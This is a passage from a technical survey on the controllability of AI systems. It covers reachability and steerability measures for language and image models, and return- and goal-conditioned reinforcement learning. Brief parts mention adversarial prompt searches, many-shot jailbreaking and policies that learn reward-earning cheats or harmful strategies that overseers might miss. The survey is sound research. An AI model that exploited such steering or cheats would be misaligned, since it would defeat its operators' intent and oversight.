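For oversight, the kind of behaviour and the outcome matter more than the exact words. An overseer who sends a stop signal needs the process to end every time, but the wording of the reply can vary. Random variation is acceptable if every likely action is safe. In one of Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was supposed to choose options 1 and 5 equally often and never choose 2, 3 or 4. It chose option 1 in all 200 calls. If the forbidden options were dangerous, an overseer would care far more that the model avoided them than that it missed the even split. Even so, 200 calls without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

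Identical tokens are most useful in testing. If a developer changes a system and its output changes, a reproducible server rules out other users' requests as the cause. But a test at temperature zero shows only one response to each prompt. If a model in ordinary use samples at temperature 1 and misbehaves in 1% of its responses, the single greedy response may well look fine, and even 100 sampled responses have a 37% chance of containing no misbehaviour. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against making deterministic inference the norm. A tester can make sampled runs repeatable by recording the seed, the number that starts the software's random-number generator, and using a server whose arithmetic does not depend on batch size. Running the test with a range of seeds then shows how the model's behaviour varies.

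In creative work, the same signal should produce varied outputs of the same kind. Someone who asks for twenty bedtime stories about a fox wants a fox in all of them and twenty different plots, not just different wording. Zhao and colleagues asked models for 1,000 descriptions of a person in a coat, with seven coat colours equally likely, and Llama-3.3 made the coat green in 96% of them. A count of distinct texts could miss this, so a test of variety has to check the features the user wanted to vary.

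## How is controllability measured, and how do current models score?

Calculating mutual information requires the probability of every behaviour under every signal. Nobody can list every text that a language model might write, so researchers have developed measures that need only samples, including reachability, steerability indices, the goal-space measure and the reproduction test. A model can do well on one and badly on another because they measure different parts of controllability.

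### Reachability

In control theory, an output is reachable from a starting state if some input brings it about. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to chatbots. It treats all sentences with the same meaning as one state, and concludes that a well-trained chatbot can reach any meaning, though perhaps with a small probability. This is a weak property, since a model that samples its output gives every token some chance of appearing. Soatto and colleagues therefore also define almost certain reachability, and derive conditions under which a chatbot has it for every meaning. They point out that an adversary could then also steer the chatbot to any meaning.

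Later in 2023, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, in *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), measured reachability on real models. They took short passages from Wikipedia and chose a target for the next token. A search algorithm then looked for up to ten tokens that, placed in front of the passage, would make the target the model's top choice. The results for Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B depended on the target:

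- The token that actually came next in Wikipedia was reachable more than 97% of the time.
- The 75 tokens that the model itself considered most likely were reachable at least 85% of the time.
- Targets drawn evenly from the most likely token to the least likely were reachable 46% of the time on Falcon-7B.

Bhargava and colleagues call a model k-ε controllable on a set of targets if prompts of at most k tokens can reach at least a fraction 1 − ε of them. When the targets were the tokens that actually came next in the text, ε was about 0.03 for k = 10. The true ε may be smaller, because a search can miss a prompt that exists.

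They also proved an upper bound on what prompts can reach, for a single self-attention layer. The passage moves the layer's output some distance away from the target, and k prompt tokens can cancel at most k × γ of that distance, where γ depends on the passage and the layer's weights. If the distance is greater than k × γ, no prompt of k tokens reaches the target. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) likewise treats prompt searches as lower bounds on the reachable set and theorems of this kind as upper bounds.

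The search could use any tokens, including meaningless strings, so a prompt that makes the model say "banana" need not mention fruit. These results therefore show that prompts strongly influence what models say, but not that models do what their users ask.

### GenCtrl: reachability in conversation

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, released in January 2026, test reachability with ordinary requests. They describe a conversation as a control system:

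x_t = φ(x_{t−1}, …, x₀; u_{t−1}, …, u₀)

y_t = h(x_t)

Here x₀ is the opening of the conversation, x_t is the model's response at turn t, the u terms are the user's messages and φ is the model. The function h measures the property the user wants to control, such as the length of the response. The reachable set contains every value of h that some series of messages can produce from a given opening. The controllable set contains the values that are reachable from every opening or, in practice, from at least a fraction 1 − α of openings.

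To estimate these sets, the tester divides the measurements into N bins, sends m random requests from one opening and notes which bins the responses fall into. If a bin comes up with probability p, the chance that m requests all miss it is (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing any of N such bins is then at most N(1 − p)^m, which is no more than δ if

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

The method also requires m to be at least N. The tester repeats this from k random openings and keeps only the bins that came up every time. If fewer than 1 − α of openings can reach a bin, the probability that it comes up from all k is below (1 − α)^k, so wrongly included bins become rare as k grows. Cheng and colleagues set α to 0.1 and p to 0.05 and aimed for 95% confidence. With ten bins, about 200 requests from each of 64 openings are enough to meet their conditions, for a total of nearly 13,000 conversations.

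The guarantee requires no knowledge of the model's internals, so it applies to any model whose measured output is bounded. But it holds only for the openings, requests and measuring function the tester chose, so a model that passes with polite openings may fail with hostile ones.

In the main language test, the user requests a story with a specific formality score from 0 to 1, and a separate classifier scores the result. If the score is off, the user replies that the story was too formal or too informal and gives the requested and measured scores. Without examples in the request, none of three small models could cover the whole range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B could not.

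The corrections often made models overshoot. In one conversation, Qwen3-4B had a formality target of 96.31% and wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64%. It then tried "immediately" and "without delay", and returned to "at once" after the fourth correction. Amo Alonso and Pavone argue in *Controllable AI* (2026) that reliable behaviour needs a controller that monitors and corrects the model as it runs. Feedback in conversation is a weaker substitute because the model has to infer how to act on the correction.

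Coverage of the range does not show whether each request produced the right value. Cheng and colleagues therefore also compare requests with results, and the two scores can diverge in either direction:

- Two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, covered every level of colour saturation. The correlation between the requested and actual levels was below 0.1, so a user had almost no say in which level appeared.
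- SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but it was not fully controllable on this task. A high average can hide failures from particular openings, and the controllable set excludes any output that too many openings cannot reach.

Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models covered more of the formality range when the request contained no examples. But even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random answers.

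### Steerability indices

Reachability does not account for what a model does by default. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) measures how far prompts can move a model from that starting point. It tests 32 traits, such as agreeableness or the belief that the ends justify the means. The system prompt tells the model to follow k principles, such as "I like pushing people around". The model then answers yes or no when asked whether it would say other statements about the same trait.

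From the answers, the researchers estimate a probability distribution for how strongly the model shows the trait. Let p be this distribution without steering, p_k the distribution with k principles, and p⁺ and p⁻ the distributions if every answer fitted the trait or its opposite. The index for steering towards the trait is

γ_k⁺ = [W(p, p⁺) − W(p_k, p⁺)] / W(p⁺, p⁻)

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If one reduces each distribution to the share of answers that fit the trait, the index is the change in that share. A model that goes from 70% to 90% scores 0.2, and a model that moves the wrong way gets a negative score.

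Most of the six models tested were easier to steer away from a trait than towards it. With one principle, Llama-3-8B moved by an average of 0.22 of the range towards a trait and 0.56 away from it. IBM's Granite-7B moved by only 0.05 towards and 0.16 away.

A model that responds well to steering can still have a low index if it starts near the end of the range. If it already agrees with 90% of the statements that fit a trait, for example, it can gain at most 0.1. Miehling and colleagues found such starting points, including Phi-3-mini's on openness, so this ceiling may explain part of the asymmetry.

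Adding principles usually moved a model further, and the more advanced models needed fewer to reach their limit. The trend sometimes reversed, especially for Phi-3-medium. This may be because a list of bad principles resembles many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of forbidden behaviour, and the model may have defences against it.

The test's yes-or-no answers also may not match what a model does in free conversation. Each statement has a label for only one trait, so the test could not detect whether making a model more agreeable also changed its politics.

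### The goal-space measure

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, designed a test for such side effects. Models rewrite a text to change some of its properties, and fixed formulas score four properties from 0 to 1: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. Each text is then a point in a four-dimensional goal space. If z₀ is the original text, z* the requested point and ẑ the model's rewrite, the steering error is the distance ‖z* − ẑ‖. It has two components:

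miscalibration = error along the requested direction / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = error at right angles to that direction / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Miscalibration measures how far the model overshot or undershot the requested change, as a fraction of that change. Orthogonality measures side effects on attributes the user didn't ask to change. For example, a user asks for reading difficulty to go from 0.3 to 0.7 while formality stays at 0.3, and the model raises both to 0.6. Difficulty is 0.1 short of a requested change of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.25. Formality rose by 0.3, and the combined change in both attributes is √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.42 ≈ 0.71. This is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one, which here is 45°.

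The main test had 2,048 requests, which paired each of 64 texts (news articles, Reddit posts, novel extracts and television synopses) with 32 goals. In each request, the model had to change three named properties, by amounts given in words such as "slightly" or "much", and change nothing else. The goals were spread evenly, so a rare request such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as a common one.

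Choosing goals at random would give a median steering error of 0.770, compared with 0.452 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1. Larger models were better calibrated. In the Llama 3.1 family, median miscalibration was 0.667 with 8 billion parameters and 0.455 with 70 billion. Side effects hardly decreased with size. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median orthogonality of any model, at 0.718, which means that half of its rewrites moved at least 46° away from the requested direction. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models showed a similar pattern.

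Many side effects follow patterns in ordinary writing, where difficult texts tend to be formal. Llama-3.3-70B had a median error of 0.404 when asked to change difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when asked to change them in opposite directions.

More detailed prompts improved calibration but left severe side effects. Generating several rewrites and keeping the best worked better. With four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B reached an error of 0.404 and beat a single attempt by GPT-4.1. The small model could therefore write better responses than it usually did. But selecting them requires knowing the goal's exact coordinates, and doubling the number of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031 each time.

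Chang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, giving higher rewards to rewrites with lower steering error. They used a simpler setting with only two properties, difficulty and formality, and one change per request. The table shows average scores on texts not used in training.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
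| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training brought the model much closer to its targets but did not reduce side effects. The side-effect comparison slightly favors the original model, because before training stopped the copying, it left 13% of the texts unchanged and so caused no side effects in them.

The paper also reports that training cut the gap in side effects between requests for matching and opposite changes from 0.114 to 0.005. The gap narrowed mostly because side effects increased on matching changes, the easier requests. Orthogonality, which measures these side effects, rose from 0.216 to 0.322 on matching changes and fell only from 0.330 to 0.317 on opposite changes.

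Fixed formulas make the scores reproducible, but they capture only part of what words such as "formal" mean. The formality formula counts parts of speech, and in one rewrite the trained model made a text less formal by adding adverbs and interjections. The additions lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33 and raised the reading level from grade 9.9 to 12.6. A language model judge's judgments matched the formulas on the direction of change 67% of the time for vocabulary and 84% for length.

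### The reproduction test

A model might fail a request because it cannot produce the desired output at all, or because the user cannot get it to. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate these causes. They give every output a reward according to how well it suits the user, and split the shortfall in two:

best possible − achieved = (best possible − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − achieved)

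The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. To isolate the steerability gap, researchers sample an output from a model, show it to a person and ask that person to recreate it with the same model. This ensures that the model can produce the target. Other people then judge how close the attempt came to the target.

The main study tested ten image generators, including DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, with 277 participants, who had five attempts at each target. Judges found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with 10%. The fifth image was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

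Much of the progress over five attempts seems to have come from luck. The researchers gave a language model each participant's first prompt and asked it to write variations without seeing any images. With the same number of attempts, the best of these variations gained 52% as much as the participants' best attempts did.

Both poor descriptions and the model's failure to follow prompts caused problems. In 54% of cases, judges thought a participant's first prompt described the target better than it described the image the model made from that prompt.

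A smaller study tested five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants saw a news headline and a stylized version of it, and had to get the model to turn the first into the second. They could not use words that appeared only in the stylized version, which stopped them from dictating the answer but also made the task harder than most real requests. Judges were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and later attempts were not reliably better than first ones.

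The kind of signal made a large difference to how closely people could match a target image. In another experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.4, participants wrote one prompt and then repeatedly chose between the current image and two variations of it. Reinforcement learning on simulated users had set how different the variations should be. On images from ordinary captions, similarity to the target improved by 0.053 over five attempts, compared with 0.025 for people who rewrote their prompts. On geometric tile patterns, which are hard to describe in words, the improvements were 0.072 and 0.029.

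### Why the measures disagree

The differences are clearest for policies that are plainly not controllable. The table shows how each measure would score three of them.

| Policy | Reachability | Steerability index | Goal-space measure | Reproduction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random, whatever the signal | Full coverage | 0 | Large error | Poor |
| Always gives the same output | One output | 0 | Large error | Perfect |
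| Does the opposite of each request | Full coverage | Negative | Large error, no side effects | Poor until the user notices the reversal |

Reachability measures variety. Chance alone can produce variety when a model samples its responses, so full coverage is better evidence of control under greedy decoding. The steerability index and the goal-space measure account for correct meaning by comparing the change with the one the tester requested. The reproduction test also accounts for it, with a person as the judge, but doesn't require variety. Vafa and colleagues point out that a model with only one possible output would be perfectly steerable. They confirmed the trade-off by restricting Stable Diffusion to fewer random seeds, which made its images easier to recreate but reduced the number it could make.

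None of the four has a separate measure of determinism. Chang and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main comparison of models, and Cheng and colleagues used it for most of their tests. When Cheng and colleagues sampled responses instead, the outputs were more spread out and matched the requests less well. Scores from greedy decoding may therefore overstate how controllable a model is when it samples in ordinary use.

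Scores also depend on who or what chooses the input. The 97% reachability result from 2023 and the 17% satisfaction result from 2025 come from different models, but the tasks differ even more. A search algorithm that can try any string to produce one token has a far easier task than a person who has five attempts to produce a whole headline using ordinary words. Reachability is therefore more relevant to what an attacker could make a model do, and the reproduction test is more relevant to what a typical user can achieve.

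How much model size improves controllability also depends on the measure. Larger models were more controllable when Cheng and colleagues measured one property at a time. Size helped much less in goal space, where a model must also leave other properties unchanged.

### Scores for newer models

There appear to be no published scores on any of these four measures for the leading models of 2026. Cheng and colleagues published in 2026 but tested small models from 2025. The other results are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how controllable the best current models are.

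Other benchmarks from 2026 mostly compare ways of steering a model. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 with increasingly specific targets, such as sounding enthusiastic, then using celebratory language, then including the word "hooray". On Gemma-2-9B, written prompts scored about 3 out of 4 at every level of specificity. The strongest version of activation steering fell from 2.94 on the broadest targets to 1.72 on the narrowest, and two simpler versions fell below 0.1.

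*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026) measures how well steering produces the intended behaviour and, separately, its side effects on language quality, general abilities and safety. *RealControlBench* (October 2026) tested steering on tasks that include using tools and controlling the length of a model's reasoning. Across three models, no method was consistently best, and prompting remained a strong baseline.

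## How does a policy learn to produce a requested return, goal or skill?

Training on labelled examples requires recordings in which each action comes with a signal. Writing the signals by hand is slow, but when the signal is a goal or a total reward, the result of each recording can supply it. Suppose a delivery robot sets out for the station, takes a wrong turn and ends up at the museum. The trip failed as an attempt to reach the station, but it is a good example of how to reach the museum. Hindsight labelling makes use of such examples in four steps:

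1. A policy acts, and the software records its states, actions and rewards. The policy can be poor or even random.
2. The software labels each recording with the goal it reached or the return it collected (its total reward), whatever the policy was supposed to do.
3. A new policy learns to predict each recorded action from the state and the label.
4. The operator supplies the label for the result they want, and the policy takes the actions that go with that label in the recordings.

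*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains that changing the goal label is legitimate because the goal is only an input to the policy and doesn't affect how the world responds to an action. The paper traces relabelling to Kaelbling in 1993 and its most common form to Hindsight Experience Replay in 2017. Language models can learn from labels in a similar way. Quark, for example, uses labels to remove unwanted behaviour.

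### Upside-down reinforcement learning and the decision transformer

Many reinforcement learning methods predict the return an action will bring. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) reverses this with a policy that takes the desired return as an input and outputs an action. The policy takes commands such as "get a return of 1 in two steps".

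In their smallest example, the agent starts with two possible actions. The first gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state where the only move gives a reward of −1. The second gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The command "get 1 in one step" therefore requires the second action, while "get 1 in two steps" requires the first. After the first action, the software updates the command to "get −1 in one step", which the last move fulfils.

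In a problem this small, the probability of an action can be found by counting what fraction of the recorded segments with the same starting state and the requested return and length began with that action. In larger problems, most combinations of state, return and length never occur in the recordings, so a neural network has to generalize from similar ones. After each round of training, the software requests returns at or somewhat above the average of the best episodes so far, adds the resulting episodes to the recordings, and trains again.

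In a simulated moon landing task, the returns one trained agent obtained had a correlation of about 0.98 with the returns requested. Some other agents did not produce very low returns when asked to. Adding the command to the state as extra input numbers gave very inconsistent results, so Srivastava and colleagues used networks in which the command modifies the network's internal values, as FiLM does in the racing drone.

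*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the architecture of GPT language models. Each recording becomes a repeating sequence of return-to-go, state and action, where the return-to-go is the total reward still to come. At run time, the operator sets the first return-to-go, and the software subtracts each reward as it arrives.

Training a policy on episodes labelled with their returns can produce good behaviour from poor recordings. In one game, the agent had to pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third. Random moves succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 random episodes, the decision transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time when asked for success, while a policy that imitated all the episodes without labels succeeded 1.6% of the time.

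Much of the benefit comes from selecting the right recordings. On robot-control tasks with plentiful data, a policy that imitated only the best 10% of the recordings scored 56.7 on average, compared with 56.1 for the decision transformer. But such a policy has only one level of performance, whereas a return-conditioned policy can in principle reproduce others too. On four Atari games with little data, the decision transformer scored higher than the policy trained on the best 10%, probably because it learned from all the recordings.

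The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the inability to stitch trajectories together as the central limitation of this approach. Suppose some recordings go from a depot to the station and others from the station to the museum, but none goes from the depot to the museum. A method that learns the value of each step can join the two halves. Hindsight labelling gives no example that starts at the depot with the label "museum", so the policy can make the trip only if the network happens to generalize. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener et al., 2022) shows that return-conditioned policies cannot, in general, stitch trajectories, even with unlimited data.

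### When luck decides the outcome

Hindsight labelling treats whatever the policy did before a result as a good way to get that result. This is a mistake if the result was due to luck. With unlimited data, the policy that the training produces is

π(a|s,g) = β(a|s) × P(g|s,a) / P(g|s)

Here g is the requested return and β is the policy that made the recordings. Training therefore raises the probability of any action that was followed by g more often than average, even if it usually leads to a different return.

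Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, give an example with two actions. A gamble pays 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, and a safe option always pays 10. The formula gives these results for the three returns that occur in the recordings:

| Requested return | What the policy does | How often it gets that return | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Always gambles | 1% | 1 |
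| 10 | Always takes the safe option | 100% | 10 |
| 0 | Always gambles | 99% | 1 |

Every recording with a return of 100 contains the gamble, so a policy asked for 100 always gambles and usually gets nothing. It also always gambles when asked for 0. In this example, the operator can avoid the problem by asking for 10, but that requires knowing which returns depend on luck.

Sometimes a policy fails to produce even a modest return. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which a safe action always pays 1, while one of the gambles pays 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. If the recordings contain both equally often, a third of the episodes that paid 1 contain the gamble. A policy asked for 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2.5 ≈ −0.17. More data does not help. On a simplified version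 of the puzzle game 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million frames did not improve the return-conditioned policy.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let ε be the greatest chance that the world departs from its usual response to an action, α the smallest share of recordings from any starting state that achieved the requested return, and H the number of steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. With unlimited data,

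average shortfall ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

In a ten-step task with ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible return of 10. If only 1% of recordings achieved the requested return (α = 0.01), the bound rises to 10.2, which is more than the possible return and so guarantees nothing. If the world is deterministic, ε is 0 and the policy achieves exactly the requested return, provided the recordings contain that return.

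Repeatedly retraining a policy on its own recordings can add to the problem. Suppose action A leads to the station 60% of the time and otherwise to the museum, and action B does the reverse. A policy that always chooses A for the station and B for the museum succeeds 60% of the time. Hindsight labelling mixes recordings of trips meant for either place, so if there are equal numbers of each, only 60% of the examples labelled "station" contain A. The retrained policy therefore chooses A for the station 60% of the time and succeeds on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of trips. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) attributes such losses to this averaging over different aims and proves that repeated rounds can make a policy steadily worse. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) reports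 a related failure for upside-down reinforcement learning.

### Taking the luck out of the label

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a policy trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if knowing the goal reveals nothing about how chance events turned out. The goal "gambled and won" fails this condition because it reveals the outcome of the bet, while "gambled" meets it. Their method, ESPER, sorts recordings into clusters that don't help predict how the world will respond, and labels each recording with its cluster's average return. On 2048, the ordinary return-conditioned policy won at most about 60% of games. With ESPER, the operator could set the policy's win rate anywhere from 30% to 80%.

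Yang and colleagues object that two very different behaviours can have the same average return and would then share a label. In *Dichotomy of Control*, a network instead learns a code z that summarizes each recording. The code may contain information about the actions, but it must satisfy two constraints at every step:

I(r_t; z | history, s_t, a_t) = 0

I(s_{t+1}; z | history, s_t, a_t) = 0

Here r_t is the reward and s_{t+1} the next state. The constraints require that, once the history, current state and action are known, z gives no further information about the reward or next state. In practice, a second network is trained to use z to distinguish the actual reward and next state from randomly drawn ones, and the training penalizes z to the extent that this works. Limiting the total information in z would not be enough, because a strict limit would also remove information about the actions,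 leaving little variety in behaviour, and a loose one would still let z carry information about luck.

In the example with two actions, won and lost gambles now have to share a code, because a code for "won" would reveal the reward. The software learns a value V(z) for each code, which is the average return of the recordings with that code. The value is 1 for the gamble and 10 for the safe option. To get a high return, the software samples many codes and gives the policy the one with the highest value.

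Yang and colleagues call the policy consistent for a code if

V(z) = the average return of the policy when given z

This provably holds if z satisfies the constraints, the recordings reflect how the world behaves, and the networks learn without error. Consistency guarantees only the average return. For example, a policy given the code for "gamble" has a predicted return of 1 but always gets either 0 or 100, because the signal determines its action but not the outcome. There is no code for getting 100, since no policy could do so reliably.

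*Dichotomy of Control* tests its method on two slot machines. The better one pays out 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the recordings, and the worse one pays out 10% of the time. Half of the recorded wins come from each machine, so a policy asked for a win chooses between them at random and wins 50% of the time. The paper's method came close to the best possible 90%. It also handled slippery ice better in a navigation game, especially when the recordings were poor, but it cannot stitch parts of different trajectories together.

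### Matching the requested return more closely

Even when luck has little effect, the achieved return can be far from the requested one. Chen and colleagues reported an almost perfect match on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. But Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, found that decision transformers hardly responded to the requested return on the same task. The results may differ partly because Yang and Zhang requested returns across the benchmark's whole range, including levels that some sets of recordings never reach.

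Q-ALIGN DT uses a Q-function, a network that estimates the total future reward after an action. During training, the method shifts the requested return by a random amount δ and compares the policy's new action with its original one. If a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value, or a lower request leads to one with a higher estimated value, the policy receives a penalty equal to the difference between the two values. Otherwise there is no penalty.

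This penalty corrects only the order. A policy that ignored the request completely would incur no penalty, because its two actions would be identical. The policy still has to learn which return goes with which behaviour from the ordinary imitation loss.

The table shows the average error over nine sets of recordings of simulated walkers and runners, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. It also shows each method's total score on the same sets when the goal was a high return.

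| Method | Error in matching the request | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 21.39 | 685.4 |
| QT, which also pushes actions towards high estimated value | 34.22 | 808.6 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 9.01 | 856.9 |

QT got higher returns than the decision transformer but matched requests less well, because it aims for high-value actions whatever the operator requests. On HalfCheetah, the error of Q-ALIGN DT was 1.24 when the recordings included expert runs and 17.8 when they came from an agent that reached about a third of expert performance. No training method can easily produce a return well above anything in its data. On two of the nine datasets, an earlier model with extra attention to the requested return had a lower error than Q-ALIGN DT.

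Yang and Zhang also used the requested return to control the runner's speed, a task they had not trained the policy for. Q-ALIGN DT scored −142.3, better than the decision transformer's −764.6. A method trained on the speed task and given short expert demonstrations scored −38.6. All these tests were run in simulation. In mazes where reward comes only at the goal, Q-ALIGN DT needed extra preparation to get a reliable Q-function.

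### A goal and regions to avoid

A return compresses everything the operator wants into one number. *Prompting Decision Transformers for Zero-Shot Reach-Avoid Policies* (Li and Zitnik, 2025) presents the Reach-Avoid Decision Transformer, which instead takes a goal and any number of regions to avoid. Each region is a box defined by lower and upper limits in every state dimension.

Both parts of the signal come from hindsight labelling. The software labels each recording of random movements with its final state as the goal. It then places random boxes in the state space and adds an avoidance label, which is 1 if the recording stayed out of every box and 0 if it entered any. It also makes a second copy of each recording, with new boxes that reverse the avoidance label. Seeing the same movements with both values helps the policy learn that this label concerns the boxes. In use, the avoidance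 label is always 1.

The operator can change the number and size of the boxes without retraining the policy. In one test with unfamiliar boxes, the policy's normalized cost, which measures how much it entered them, was 35.7% lower than that of the best competing method, even though Li and Zitnik had retrained that method for those boxes. The method does not guarantee avoidance, however. A recording that missed a box by luck also gets a 1, so the problem with the gamble can recur. Still, Li and Zitnik report fewer visits to unwanted states in a model of cell reprogramming where the transitions are partly random.

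### Skills without a task

Returns and goals have a meaning before training starts. In skill discovery, the signal starts as an arbitrary code, and the policy learns to do something different for each one. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, maximize

I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)

At the start of each episode, the training algorithm draws a code z at random. The policy acts, and a second network, the discriminator, predicts the code from the states the policy visits. The policy's reward is log q(z|s) − log p(z), where q is the probability the discriminator gives to the true code and p is the probability of drawing that code. With four equally likely codes, the reward is 2 bits when q is 1, 0 when q is 1/4, and negative when q is below 1/4. The policy and the discriminator therefore improve together.

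The objective subtracts I(A;Z|S), which measures controllability in terms of actions. Eysenbach and colleagues want the code to determine where the agent goes rather than the actions it takes, because an onlooker cannot see actions that have no effect, such as gripping a cup more tightly without moving it. They also reward actions for being as random as possible, which pushes the skills apart. If two skills visited neighbouring states, random movements would often make them indistinguishable.

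*Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2019) comes closer to demanding both that each signal have a deterministic effect and that effects vary across signals. It maximizes H(s′|s) − H(s′|s,z), where s is the current state, s′ is the next state and z is the skill, so skills should have predictable effects that differ from one another.

The policies in *Diversity is All You Need* learned to run, hop and do backflips without any task reward. Some skills happened to solve standard benchmark tasks, and starting from the best skill made later training faster. But other skills consisted of falling over or flopping onto the face, and a four-legged robot learned many curved paths but no straight one. The objective rewards any skill the discriminator can recognize, whether or not it is useful, so an operator has to watch each skill to find out what behavior its code produces.

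The objective also doesn't measure how much of the state space the skills cover, as Park and colleagues showed with the robot that learned poses instead of walking. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) gives an example of two sets of skills that score equally although one explores better. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the method by default also avoids having two skills visit the same state, even when two routes to one place would be useful. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that skills learned by maximizing mutual information generally do not include the best policy for every possible task. Under some assumptions, however, they provide the best starting point for learning a task that an adversary chooses.

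### Is it safer to train agents this way?

The formula for the return-conditioned policy also provides a safety argument. If an action never occurs in the recordings, β is zero, so the action has zero probability whatever the operator requests. If people recorded a robot's deliveries and never drove it through a flower bed, the policy is unlikely to do so, even if the shortcut would raise its return and carries no penalty. A policy that searches freely for the highest reward is not limited to recorded actions. Because the agent learns from existing recordings, it also cannot cause damage by trial and error during training.

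The operator can also request a good but ordinary return instead of the highest one. Suppose 1% of recorded games contain a cheat that always gives the top score, and honest play reaches that score 1% of the time. About half of the top-scoring games then involve cheating, so a policy asked for the top score cheats about half the time. If the operator instead asks for a score typical of good honest play, the policy does not cheat, because every recorded game with the cheat ends with the top score.

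These arguments depend on what the recordings contain. Li and Zitnik used random movements, which reflect no human caution, so any safety has to come from the boxes. For some tasks, such as running a complex power grid, people may be unable to demonstrate safe behaviour. Chen and colleagues warn that malicious reward design could cause unintended behaviour, since the policy acts on whatever the recordings associate with the requested return.

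A real network also follows the formula only approximately. On the Atari game Seaquest, requesting a return higher than any in the data sometimes produced one. This helps performance, but it means the policy can do things nobody demonstrated. When outcomes depend on luck, requesting a high return can also make the policy reckless, as with the gamble.

The restraint also limits performance, because a policy that imitates people has difficulty doing much better than the best of them. Adding the agent's own episodes to the recordings can raise this limit, but a harmful strategy that earns a high return may then become common in the data. This change might be slow enough for overseers to notice and correct, particularly if human recordings always make up a fixed share of the data. It could also be sudden, because a harmful strategy may differ from an acceptable one in only a few actions.

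## How can a language model be trained to obey a control signal?

A recording of a game or a robot can be labeled with its return or end point, but a page of text has no score, so the labels for training a language model have to come from somewhere else. One early large model was trained with labels based on where each text was published.

### Control codes

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews, news sites, 45 sections of Reddit and other sources. Each training sequence opened with a control code, a token that named the source. The model learned to predict every token from the code c as well as the earlier tokens:

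p(x|c) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c)

*Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) reports around 50 codes. A person uses the model by picking a code and typing an opening. After "A knife", the code for horror stories produced a story with a screaming woman and a spider, and the code for reviews produced a review from a satisfied customer whose husband cuts his own meat. After "My neighbor is", one code produced a plea for advice and another produced a legal dispute about a pool.

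Codes could also be combined, for example by adding a star rating to the code for reviews. Some training texts began with the web address of their source page, and the model learned how addresses relate to content, so a made-up address could set the topic or even the date of a new text.

These labels take almost no effort to obtain, because anyone who collects text knows where it came from. But they can only steer the model toward the kinds of text that some source supplies. No website corresponds to true text or inoffensive text in general, so no code of this kind can select for either quality. Keskar and colleagues illustrate the codes with sample texts, which show that a code can work but not how often it does.

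### Good and bad labels in pretraining

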